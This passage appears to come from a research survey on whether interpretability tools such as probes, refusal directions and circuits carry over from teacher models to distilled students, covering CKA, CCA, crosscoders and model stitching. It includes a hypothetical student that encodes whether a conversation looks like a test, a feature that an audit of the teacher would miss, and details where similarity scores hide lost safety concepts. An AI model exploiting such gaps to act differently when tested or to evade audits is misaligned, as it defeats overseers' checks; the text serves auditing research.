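The KL students were slightly better than their teachers at naming the bird, but their last layer had lost almost all information about the attribute. A test of class accuracy would not have revealed the loss. Training a new probe on that layer would not have helped either, because the score measures what a linear classifier can read there. The logit-matched students kept most of the attribute information, though they scored 17 to 20 percentage points below the teacher.

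The other datasets showed the same pattern in the CCA scores. On synthetic points with seven labels, every student reached 99.9% accuracy, but the mean CCA was 0.58 for KL students and 0.999 for both kinds of logit-matched student. On CIFAR-100, where the student networks differed in size from the teacher's, the scores were 0.52 for KL and about 0.76 for logit matching. Nielsen and colleagues also varied the bird students' representations from two to ten dimensions. With more dimensions, logit-matched students came closer to the teacher on every measure. KL students quickly matched the teacher's class accuracy but remained inaccurate on the attribute.

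The bird experiment was a severe test because the teacher had learned to put information in its last layer that the class labels did not require, and a student could learn that information only from the relative probabilities of unlikely classes. A safety-relevant concept could be in the same position, but many concepts also affect the probabilities of likely tokens, which KL constrains. Part of the gap may come from optimisation. On the birds and the synthetic points, the logit-matched students ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the KL students had not fully minimised their own loss. And since the models used features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, the attribute may have survived in earlier layers that the experiment did not examine.

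The evidence has three larger gaps. The theory and measurements cover only the last layer. Most of the bounds assume that the two models' representations have the same length, so they don't apply to many students. Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models, for which matching 128,000 logits at every position may be harder to optimise. They also note that if a teacher's scores for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, logit matching teaches the student to copy that noise.

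### Why earlier layers have more freedom

Probes, refusal directions and circuits often involve a model's middle layers. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe extending the identifiability result to those layers as an open problem. The proof works at the last layer because every dimension there affects some token's logit through a known formula, but a middle layer can hold information that later layers ignore.

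Suppose a teacher and a student model both have to refuse harmful requests. Let a be 1 if the request is harmful, and let b be 1 if the conversation looks like a test. The teacher's hidden layer holds (a, 0) and the student's holds (a, b), and both refuse exactly when a is 1. Their outputs agree on every input, but a probe for b works only on the student, because no linear map from (a, 0) can produce b. An auditor who correctly found no feature that tracks testing in the teacher would be wrong to conclude the same about the student.

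Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom of this kind exists in a simple network. The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation W₁x, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer but not the output. A linear map can undo that change. But the hidden layer can also carry input directions that are irrelevant to the task, such as b in the example, as long as W₂ ignores them or cancels their effect. Such networks don't satisfy the diversity condition, so they don't contradict the theorem about last layers.

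The researchers divided the networks that solve a task perfectly into several types. In the least constrained types, the hidden representations can form almost any pattern. For example, they chose weights that arranged the representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. In solutions that minimise the size of the weights, or of the readout weights and hidden activations, the representations are unique up to rotations and reflections, and the task data determine how similar the representations of any two inputs are.

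This difference in type affected similarity scores more than whether two networks computed the same function. Representations with irrelevant information could predict those with less of it well, even between networks with different functions, but prediction in the other direction was poor. In another simulation, the researchers trained a linear decoder on one network's hidden layer, then gradually changed the weights without changing the function, and the decoder's error rose rapidly. A teacher's probe could fail in the same way if an auditor applies it unchanged to a student, even if the outputs match perfectly.

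Braun and colleagues then looked for pressures that would favour the constrained solutions. Good performance on new data did not favour them, and neither did robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights did. With suitably scaled random noise of this type, the expected loss is, up to a constant,

( ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² ) / 2P

where X holds the P training inputs. The loss is lowest when the hidden activations and readout weights are as small as possible.

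Training a model to withstand quantization may push it towards these solutions, because rounding disturbs its weights, though rounding errors are not quite the independent random noise of the theorem. Weight decay, which developers commonly use, may have a similar effect because it penalises large weights. But even minimal solutions match only if they solve the same task on the same data, and a student usually trains on different data from its teacher. The theorem also describes what is possible without assuming a particular training method, so it does not predict how often training produces the stranger arrangements.

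Nonlinear networks can also have different internal representations while producing the same outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its activations on 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels on any of the training set. Changes that preserve the outputs exactly include duplicating a neuron and halving both copies' outgoing weights, or adding a neuron whose output is unused. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad class of such changes can be reduced to adding, duplicating or scaling features. The paper uses this result to split a representation's geometry into an essential part and an auxiliary part. The auxiliary part can vary more as a network gets larger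 than its task requires, so a large teacher has more of this freedom than a small student. Pruning could remove duplicated or unused neurons and lower the similarity score between the original and pruned models without affecting anything the model uses.

### One network, many circuits

A further problem for circuit claims is that a single model may have several circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every candidate circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

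The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers tried two strategies that interpretability researchers use on larger models:

- **Find the circuit, then interpret it.** They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the remainders that still computed XOR perfectly. This left 85 circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total.
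- **Choose an algorithm, then find it.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. To count as perfect, a match had to predict the effect of every intervention on those neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

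These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large language models. Their test for a circuit was also fairly lenient, because it required the circuit to work alone but did not require the behaviour to fail when the circuit was removed. Haskins and Adams instead chose components by the effect of removing them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria of this kind could help, but they found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

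If a teacher has many valid circuits, finding different ones in the teacher and student is weak evidence that they work differently, since two searches of the teacher alone might also find different circuits. For the same reason, finding the same circuit in both is limited evidence that they share a mechanism. A comparison therefore needs a baseline, which the auditor can get by repeating the search on the teacher with different prompts or settings and measuring how much its circuits vary.

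Some researchers would say that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it correctly predicts a model's behaviour and lets people control it. That standard is reasonable for many audits, but the predictions have to hold for the model in use.

### The case that hard tasks force similar solutions

The results so far show how different two networks with the same outputs can be internally. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that such networks can differ only a little if the task is hard and neither network has redundant parts. Their theory grew out of comparisons between artificial networks and brains, but its theorems apply to any two networks that meet the conditions.

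Two networks are weakly aligned if a linear map (plus a constant shift) turns one's representations into the other's, and strongly aligned if their individual units match up to a change of scale. One theorem shows that weak alignment in two adjacent layers forces strong alignment of the units that matter between them. The reason is clearest for the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. A network's response bends wherever the input to one of its units crosses zero. A linear map cannot create or remove a bend, so if linear maps relate the two networks both before and after the ReLU step, their bends must occur in the same places. Because each bend comes from a particular unit, the matching bends pair up the units of the two networks.

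The guarantee depends on how many units the task requires. If a layer has d units and any network of that design needs at least k of them active in this way to do the task, the theorem guarantees matches for at least k/d of the units. For example, if the layer has 4,000 units and the task needs at least 1,000, the theorem guarantees matches for at least a quarter of the units.

A second theorem, called zippering, works backwards from the last layer. Suppose the last layers of two networks are weakly aligned and no layer has redundant units. The networks then build the same function from two sets of bends. Except in rare cases, they can do so only if the bends are the same, so the units one layer earlier must match. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn. The theorem also covers some pairs of networks with different widths or depths, provided that the auditor can pair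 up corresponding layers and units.

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi reach a more limited conclusion. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Weak alignment spreads backwards through this stream, but the stream's individual coordinates need not match. MLP units and whole attention heads can match strongly. If the conditions held, an auditor could look for a counterpart to each important head and could hope to translate a residual-stream probe with a linear map. The auditor could not expect to copy the probe unchanged.

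Compressed models may well fail these conditions, starting with the requirement that the last layers match. The shuffled-arrow construction shows that a low KL loss does not guarantee this match. Zippering has a version for approximate matches, but errors can grow at every step. If each layer could double the error, guaranteeing even a 90% match for half of 4,096 units after ten layers would require a last-layer error below about 0.004. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the real growth rates, so nobody knows how strict the bound is for a particular model. The bound also covers only the inputs on which the last layers match, so a student distilled on everyday conversations has no guarantee on jailbreaks.

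The more basic disagreement is about how much of each layer is redundant. Yamins and Nayebi accept that redundant features can make raw similarity scores differ widely, and they build on the decomposition by Theiss and colleagues to separate those features from a shared core. But they expect the core to make up a substantial part of each layer in real models. Their main argument is that larger language models keep achieving lower losses, which suggests that the extra units are useful.

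Successful compression, however, suggests that the task does not require all of the teacher's units. If a student with half as many units in a layer, but otherwise the same design, matched the teacher's loss, the task would require at most half of the teacher's units in that layer, and the theorem would guarantee matches for at most half of them. Students usually do somewhat worse than their teachers, so the task may require more units than the student has. Pruning also makes it less safe to assume that a network's weights are typical, as the theorem does. A randomly chosen set of weights would almost never be an exception to the theorem. But it would also almost never contain thousands of exact zeros, which unstructured pruning creates on purpose.

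Developers could measure part of this directly. Yamins and Nayebi list pruning and ablation curves among the ways to estimate how many units a task requires, and a developer who prunes a model step by step already has most of the data. If the loss rises after only a few units are removed, the layer had little redundancy and the theory's guarantee covers more of it. If half the units can be removed with almost no rise in loss, the guarantee does not cover a large part of the teacher's layer.

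## Measuring similarity between teacher and student representations

No theorem guarantees that a distilled student's middle layers match its teacher's, so an auditor with access to both models has to measure the match. Auditors usually run both models on the same inputs and summarise the similarity of their activations as one number between 0 and 1. Two common scores are centred kernel alignment (CKA) and mean canonical correlation (mean CCA).

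### CKA and CCA

Let X hold the teacher's activations at one layer, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each dimension. Let Y hold the student's activations on the same inputs. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain the score as a comparison of two tables. Each table lists the dot products between one model's representations of every pair of inputs, and CKA measures how well the tables agree. The models can therefore have different widths.

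CCA finds a weighted sum of the teacher's dimensions and a weighted sum of the student's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the one before, and continues until the narrower model has no dimensions left. If m is the smaller width and ρᵢ are the correlations,

mean CCA = (1/m) Σ ρᵢ

CKA stays the same if either representation is rotated, reflected or multiplied by a constant. Mean CCA is also unchanged by any other invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions more than others. CCA therefore comes closer to measuring whether a probe could be translated between the models, while CKA comes closer to measuring whether they place the same inputs near each other. Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale is informative because networks trained from different random weights tend to have similar high-variance directions.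 But in CKA, a direction with ten times the variance of another counts for about a hundred times as much.

Suppose a teacher's layer has two uncorrelated directions, one that tracks the topic of a request (variance 100) and one that tracks whether the request is harmful (variance 1). Later layers can still fully use the harm direction by giving it large weights. The table gives both scores for five possible students, assuming plenty of test inputs.

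| Student's representation | CKA | Mean CCA | Can a linear probe read harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions, rotated | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Both, with harm stretched tenfold | 0.71 | 1 | Yes |
| Topic only | 0.99995 | 1 | No |
| Topic, plus unrelated noise of variance 1 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | No |
| Both, plus unrelated noise of variance 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 | Yes |

For the student that keeps only the topic, CKA is 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100), or about 0.99995, even though the student has lost the harm concept. Mean CCA doesn't detect the loss either, because it averages over the narrower model's dimensions, and the student's only dimension is the topic. A narrow student can therefore get a perfect mean CCA score after losing most of what its teacher represented.

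The student with extra noise shows the opposite error. If its later layers ignore the noise, it can compute exactly what the teacher computes, yet its CKA is 0.10. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, faced this problem when training small networks to solve a task in a new way. With a penalty on CKA, a network could have kept the old solution and lowered its CKA by adding irrelevant activity. They instead penalised how well the new network's activations could linearly predict the old network's, because adding irrelevant activity does not reduce this measure.

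Duplicating features has a similar effect. If one feature in a layer of 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance is replaced with 100 copies of itself, and their outgoing weights are scaled down to match, the CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.20. Klabunde and colleagues describe how moving the representation of just one input in one of two identical sets of representations can bring their CKA almost to zero, without making the classes any harder to separate.

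An auditor who cares about harm can avoid both errors by predicting the teacher's harm score from the student's activations on held-out inputs. This prediction succeeds completely in the table rows with "Yes" in the last column and fails completely in the other rows.

### Sample size, outliers and the choice of layer

The standard CKA estimate is too high when there are few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. For two models of equal width p, it reduces to

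CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

With 4,096 dimensions, unrelated activations would have a CKA score of about 0.98 on 100 inputs, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.04 on 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the bias is usually smaller. Most of it comes from each input's dot product with itself, which is large whether or not the models agree. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this and can fall slightly below zero. Murphy and colleagues also recommend a shuffled control, which pairs one model's activations for each input with the other model's activations for a different input. When they compared image networks with brain recordings, shuffling hardly changed the standard score, while the debiased score fell to zero.

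Debiasing does not help with outliers. Many transformers have a few dimensions with enormous activations, which can dominate CKA just as the topic direction did. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5, another small language model. The middle-layer CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 to 0.82 for copies with random weights. A score based on whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both models was higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the random copies (0.05 to 0.06). Averaging activations over a whole text can also mislead. In the causal models, the first token's activation was so large that almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1 until the study left that token out.

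When the student has fewer layers than the teacher, an auditor must choose which layers to compare. For GPT-2 and the half-depth DistilGPT-2, *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports a mean CKA of 0.92 when layers are paired by relative depth and 0.75 when they are paired by number. An auditor who searches for the best-matching teacher layer will get a higher score partly by chance, so it is better to fix the pairing in advance and include the layer that the safety tool reads.

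Scores also need a baseline from related models. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student with three teachers from the same family before any distillation from them. The mean CKA over the first 25 of 28 layers was already 0.987 to 0.992. A score of 0.99 after distillation would therefore be almost no evidence of what the student had learned from those teachers.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour or interventions

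Training a student to match a teacher's outputs does not reliably make its representations more similar to the teacher's. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation raised similarity scores for image classifiers, but in its language experiments, distilled students were often less similar to the teacher than baseline students were.

Evidence linking the scores to behaviour is mixed. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether several scores tracked differences in model behaviour, such as those seen after removing important directions or on unfamiliar data. CKA tracked errors on unfamiliar data poorly. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining distance, did well on most of the tests. Klabunde and colleagues' survey of later work found no measure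 that was consistently best.

In *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025), a distillation study of models that process images and text, the student's performance and its CKA with the teacher did both fall when a larger teacher replaced a smaller one. But the study calculated CKA only for pairs in which the larger teacher had produced a worse student, so it doesn't show whether CKA would also have fallen where the larger teacher helped.

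Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the reverse relationship in language models that were not teacher and student. Across 14 models and 800 reasoning problems, CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Sample size may explain some of this gap, because the study used the uncorrected CKA formula and the groups of problems differed in size. CKA was 0.912 on the just five problems that every model solved. Even so, an auditor probably could not tell from scores like these whether two models agree.

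Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to others. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the probe used, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed. The models seemed to share some information that had little effect on their answers, though choosing an answer doesn't obviously require an estimate of whether it will be correct.

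For safety tools, the more relevant test is whether an intervention found in one model works in another. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate activations between models. In three model pairs, the translated activation was closer to the correct activation than to 19 others 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Inserting translated activations during generation had a detectable effect in only one pair, where the output matched the intended question in 7 of 30 trials and never in the control. With so few trials, the failures in the other two pairs are weak evidence, but the study gives an example of model pairs with similar translation accuracy and different causal results.

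The best current evidence comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. Halfway through the network, the mean CKA across 17 instruction-tuned models was 0.84, against 0.01 for shuffled inputs. The researchers then carried refusal directions between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using linear maps that they fitted on unlabelled prompts. They measured how much refusal of harmless requests each carried direction caused, as a percentage of the effect of the receiving model's own direction:

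| Prompts used to fit the map | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% |
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 54% |
| The same questions, plus harmful and harmless instructions | 102% |

The models and their CKA were the same in all three cases, so CKA could not have been used to predict which attempt would work. The outcome depended on whether the prompts varied along the direction being transferred. Fitting a map only on harmless maths prompts gives it no information about harm. Sixteen harmful and sixteen harmless prompts were enough to raise the average to 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%.

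These results are encouraging for a student that has a similar linear relationship with its teacher. Armstrong and colleagues also found that linear maps fit better between models with more similar geometry, with a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.67, so similarity scores give some indication of whether a map is worth trying. But these were general-purpose models, each fully trained, rather than students compressed so far that they had to lose something. The study tested directions and a simple probe, but not circuits or sparse autoencoder features.

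### Crosscoders

A single score can't tell an auditor which concepts two models share. A crosscoder gives a finer comparison by extending the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same token and produces one list of feature activations:

f = ReLU( E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b )

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations, E₁ and E₂ are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. Each feature k then has two decoder vectors, d₁ₖ and d₂ₖ, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two models' activations. Training minimises

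reconstruction error + λ Σ fₖ ( ‖d₁ₖ‖ + ‖d₂ₖ‖ )

where the second term keeps most features inactive and λ sets its strength. The relative lengths of the decoder vectors indicate where the feature is present. The share ‖d₂ₖ‖ / ( ‖d₁ₖ‖ + ‖d₂ₖ‖ ) is 0.5 if the feature is equally strong in both models, near 0 if only model 1 has it, and near 1 if only model 2 has it. Since each model has its own matrices, the method works for models of different widths.

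Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on Qwen models before and after DeepSeek fine-tuned them on R1's text. They studied the middle layer of models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using 400 million tokens of reasoning and general text. Most features had a share of about 0.5, meaning they were about equally strong in the original and distilled models. The features concentrated in the distilled models included some for self-correction, often active on the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation. Adding one feature's vector made a distilled model deliberate at great length over 5 − 1, while adding another's made it reach its conclusions more quickly.

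Ablating reasoning features with a share above 0.5 sharply lowered the distilled model's logits for words such as "wait" and "therefore", but hardly affected the original Qwen model's. Part of that difference came from how the researchers selected the features. They chose ones with longer vectors in the distilled model, so removing them changed its activations more.

These experiments compared the student's activations before and after distillation. R1 wrote the training text, but the crosscoder did not use its activations. A shared feature is therefore one that Qwen already had and kept, while a new feature could resemble something in R1 or be the student's own way of producing similar text. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a crosscoder that also uses the teacher's activations. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this with one dictionary for the original student,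 the distilled student and the teacher. The dictionary's reconstructions account for about 76% of the variance in the Qwen3 students' activations, so it misses part of what the models represent.

Crosscoders can also make a shared feature look unique to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses this problem, and the loss above suggests two ways it can arise:

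- **A weak feature disappears.** Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the distilled model and 0.2 in the original, with fₖ fixed at 1 and λ at 0.4. Minimising (strength − length)² + 0.4 × length gives decoder lengths of 0.8 and 0. The feature's share is 1, as if the original model lacked it entirely.
- **A shared feature splits in two.** One feature with a decoder vector of length 1 in each model costs 2λ when active. Two features, each with a vector in only one model, also cost 2λ and rebuild the activations equally well. The loss has no reason to prefer the shared version.

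The BatchTopK training method reduces both problems by dropping the penalty and allowing only a fixed number of active features per batch. Weak decoder vectors no longer shrink to zero, and a split feature takes two of the allowed places instead of one. Baek and Tegmark used the penalty, so some of their apparently new features may have existed in weaker form before distillation.

The decoder share can also wrongly count a feature as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found features whose decoder vectors had similar lengths in two models but pointed in exactly opposite directions. Opposite vectors could still play the same role if the models use different coordinates, so neither length nor direction is enough to tell whether a feature plays the same role in both. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one feature dictionary on four language models, tests this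 directly by adding a feature's vector to each model's activations and comparing the 30 tokens whose logits rise most.

A high CKA or a shared crosscoder feature is a good reason to try the teacher's probe or refusal direction on the student. But a student can have a CKA of 0.99995 with its teacher and still lack the information the probe detects, so the auditor also has to run the probe on labelled examples from the student, or intervene on the student's activations and observe its behaviour.

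## Stitching: running one model's activations through another

Stitching tests whether one model can use another model's activations. A researcher joins the first layers of one model, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver, and measures how well the joined model performs. Unlike CKA and CCA, which compare activations directly, stitching is sensitive only to differences that change the receiver's output. However, the joined model can perform well even when the two models represent quite different things.

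### The procedure and the penalty

1. Choose a layer in each model. Keep A's layers up to that point and B's layers after it, and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a small map between them, usually S(a) = Wa + c, where a is A's activation vector. The same W and c apply to every token, or to every position in an image.
3. Train only W and c, usually to lower the joined model's error on a task.
4. Measure the joined model's error on new data and subtract B's own error.

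The result is the stitching penalty:

penalty = error( A's lower layers → S → B's upper layers ) − error( B )

If B misclassifies 5% of images and the joined model 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means that B's upper layers make fewer errors with A's lower layers than with B's own.

Stitching tests different things depending on the direction. Sending a student's activations into its teacher tests whether the student's representation contains what the teacher's later layers need. The reverse tests whether the student's later layers can use the teacher's representation.

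In the earlier topic-and-harm example, the noisy student with a CKA of 0.10 would have a stitching penalty of zero, because W can remove the noise. W could not recover the harm direction from the student that kept only the topic, so the teacher's later layers would make errors on requests where harm matters. But if such requests are rare among the test inputs, the average penalty will still be small.

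### Why early studies took a low penalty as a sign of similarity

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 with hybrids of image classifiers that they called "Franken-CNNs". According to *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), some of the paired networks had learned from different data (photographs of objects or of scenes), and others had different designs, from the 8-layer AlexNet to the 50-layer ResNet-50. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports that many hybrids came close to the accuracy of the original models. Early layers sometimes worked even when the network they came from had learned a different task.

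In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to test whether all good networks learn roughly the same internals. They stitched networks with the same design, mostly ResNets, at many layers. The penalty was at most 3% when the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and at most 5% when one of them had learned all but its final layer without labels. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3%.

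A network trained on 10,000 images also became more accurate when given the lower layers of one trained on 25,000. Lower layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but lower layers from the narrow network did not improve the wide one. If the same held for distillation, a student would benefit from its teacher's lower layers, while the teacher would lose accuracy with the student's.

Bansal and colleagues' argument for similarity depended on the linear map being too weak to compute what the sender computes. When the sender was an untrained network with random weights, the penalty was high, especially at later layers. A trained sender therefore had to supply the information in a form close to what the receiver could use. By contrast, retraining all of the receiver's layers could give good results even with a random sender.

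Csiszárik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with three designs of image classifier. They trained the map to make the joined model imitate the receiver's outputs, then measured relative accuracy, which is the joined model's accuracy divided by the receiver's. Relative accuracy was 80% in the worst case and close to 100% at most layers of a ResNet-20.

### How a map can succeed without shared representations

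Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of blocks, whereas earlier studies had mostly joined corresponding layers. A sender's late layers could replace almost any earlier layer of the receiver, with accuracy near 90%, though the researchers had expected each layer to work only in place of a few neighbours. Senders with random weights mostly failed, except at very early layers, where the map could undo the little that the random network had done.

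A late layer has nearly finished classifying the image, so the map has to pass on only the class. It can do this with any activation that leads the receiving model to the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that their maps were producing unrealistic activations that still led to the right answer, but their measurements of how far the activations were from normal were inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found clearer evidence. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from those caused by unrelated images. In most cases the detectors could completely separate the activations the map produced from normal ones, although the joined model was usually very accurate. This happened even at some layers where they stitched a network to itself. The map started as the identity,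 which gives a perfect match, but training moved it away from the identity.

They also checked whether stitching could identify the right layer. A sound measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer in the same position in a second network of the same design. The table gives the share of layers each method matched correctly. ViT is a small vision transformer.

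| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT | Same position, ResNet-18 | Same position, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, map trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, map trained by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching could tell apart networks that rely on different cues. They gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, red for every 0, green for every 1, and so on. One network had learned to use only the digit's shape and another only the background colour, much like the teacher and student in the earlier circles-and-squares example. When they sent the colour network's activations into the shape network, the joined model was more accurate than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

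The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so the researchers removed the digits altogether. They trained one network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained only on grey digits. The joined model sorted the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits. Even random noise worked if it formed one cluster per class. A network trained on photographs also worked as the sender for a birdsong classifier, but only when the stitch was just before the final layer.

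Some algebra explains these results. Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, one per class, with linearly independent centres c₁ to c₁₀. For any ten activations r₁ to r₁₀ that the receiver assigns to classes 1 to 10, there is a matrix W such that Wcₖ = rₖ for every k. Such a matrix exists regardless of what put an image into its cluster, and even if the classes are in the wrong order. Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, and the stitch still worked in the later layers. The random-network control cannot reveal this problem, because an untrained network does not sort its inputs into such clusters.

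Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their most striking cases differ from ordinary stitching because the receiver had never learned the task used to train the map. That difference does not apply to the coloured digits, on which both networks were over 98% accurate. They also could not stitch every pair of networks successfully. Feeding activations from a network trained to ignore texture into an ordinary ImageNet network gave at most 49% accuracy, compared with 76% for the ImageNet network alone.

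This shortcut probably works less well on language models. An affine map from d dimensions can send at most d + 1 cluster centres to arbitrary positions, and predicting the next token in varied text requires far more distinct outputs than that. But a safety test may score only whether the model refuses or complies. With only two outcomes, almost any sender that separates the test's harmful prompts from its harmless ones would pass, whatever it used to separate them.

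### Direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity's remedy, direct matching, ignores the task while fitting the map. It chooses W and c to minimise the average distance between S(a) and the activation that the receiver would have at that layer for the same input. This is ordinary least squares, so it needs no gradient training. The researcher then runs the joined model and measures the penalty as before. Maps fitted this way gave high accuracy only when the detectors also classified the activations as normal.

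A theorem in Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, connects the quality of this fit to the penalty. Let R be the receiver's own average squared error on the task, and let E be the average squared distance that remains after the best linear match. Let κ be the most by which the receiver's later layers can stretch the distance between two activations. Then the best joined model satisfies

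joined error ≤ ( √R + κ√E )²

With R = 0.04, E = 0.01 and κ = 1, the joined error is at most 0.09. If κ is 10, the bound rises to 1.44 and is probably useless. E falls as the two representations become more similar on a form of kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. High alignment therefore leads to a low penalty if κ is modest. Insulla and colleagues note that a low penalty need not imply high alignment, and the experiments with clustered noise are an example.

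The factor κ also shows how a good match can hide an important loss. In the topic-and-harm example, a map that recovers only the topic accounts for 99% of the teacher's variance, but later layers that rely heavily on information about harm would still make errors. An auditor should therefore measure both the distance and the joined model's behaviour on inputs where the concept matters.

Direct matching can also make similar models look different. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it worked fairly well at many layers but failed at others where a task-trained map succeeded. A low penalty is stronger evidence of similarity with direct matching, because the map could not adapt to the task. Task training gives stronger evidence of a difference when the penalty is high, because even a map free to produce abnormal activations could not make the receiver work. Balogh and Jelasity still consider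 it suitable for showing that two representations are not similar.

### Testing the backward direction

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argue that direct matching does not solve the problem of different cues. Ordinary stitching asks whether the receiver can use the sender's activations. They add a backward test, which asks whether inputs that look the same to the sender also look the same to the receiver:

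1. Take a training image x and record the sender's activation at the stitching layer.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activation is almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
3. Fit the map on images like x′, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
4. Test the joined model on ordinary images, and measure how far its predictions agree with the receiver's.

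Suppose the sender uses only colour and the receiver only shape. If x is a red circle, x′ may be a red smear. The sender responds to both in the same way, but the receiver's response to the smear is unrelated to circles. The map learns that response, and the joined model then produces it for real red circles. If the two networks are insensitive to the same features, the receiver responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the map works.

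The researchers stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 network: the network itself, a copy trained from a different random start, a copy with self-supervised pretraining, and a network that relied on coloured pixels planted in the images. With ordinary stitching, including direct matching, all four agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers. In the backward test, agreement fell more steeply the more the sender differed from the receiver, and it quickly dropped to chance for the planted-pixel network.

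The method also greatly reduced another problem, in which the map itself learns to use a cue that neither network saw in training. But it works only if the targets come from the receiver. When the researchers used the true labels instead, the planted-pixel network looked similar again.

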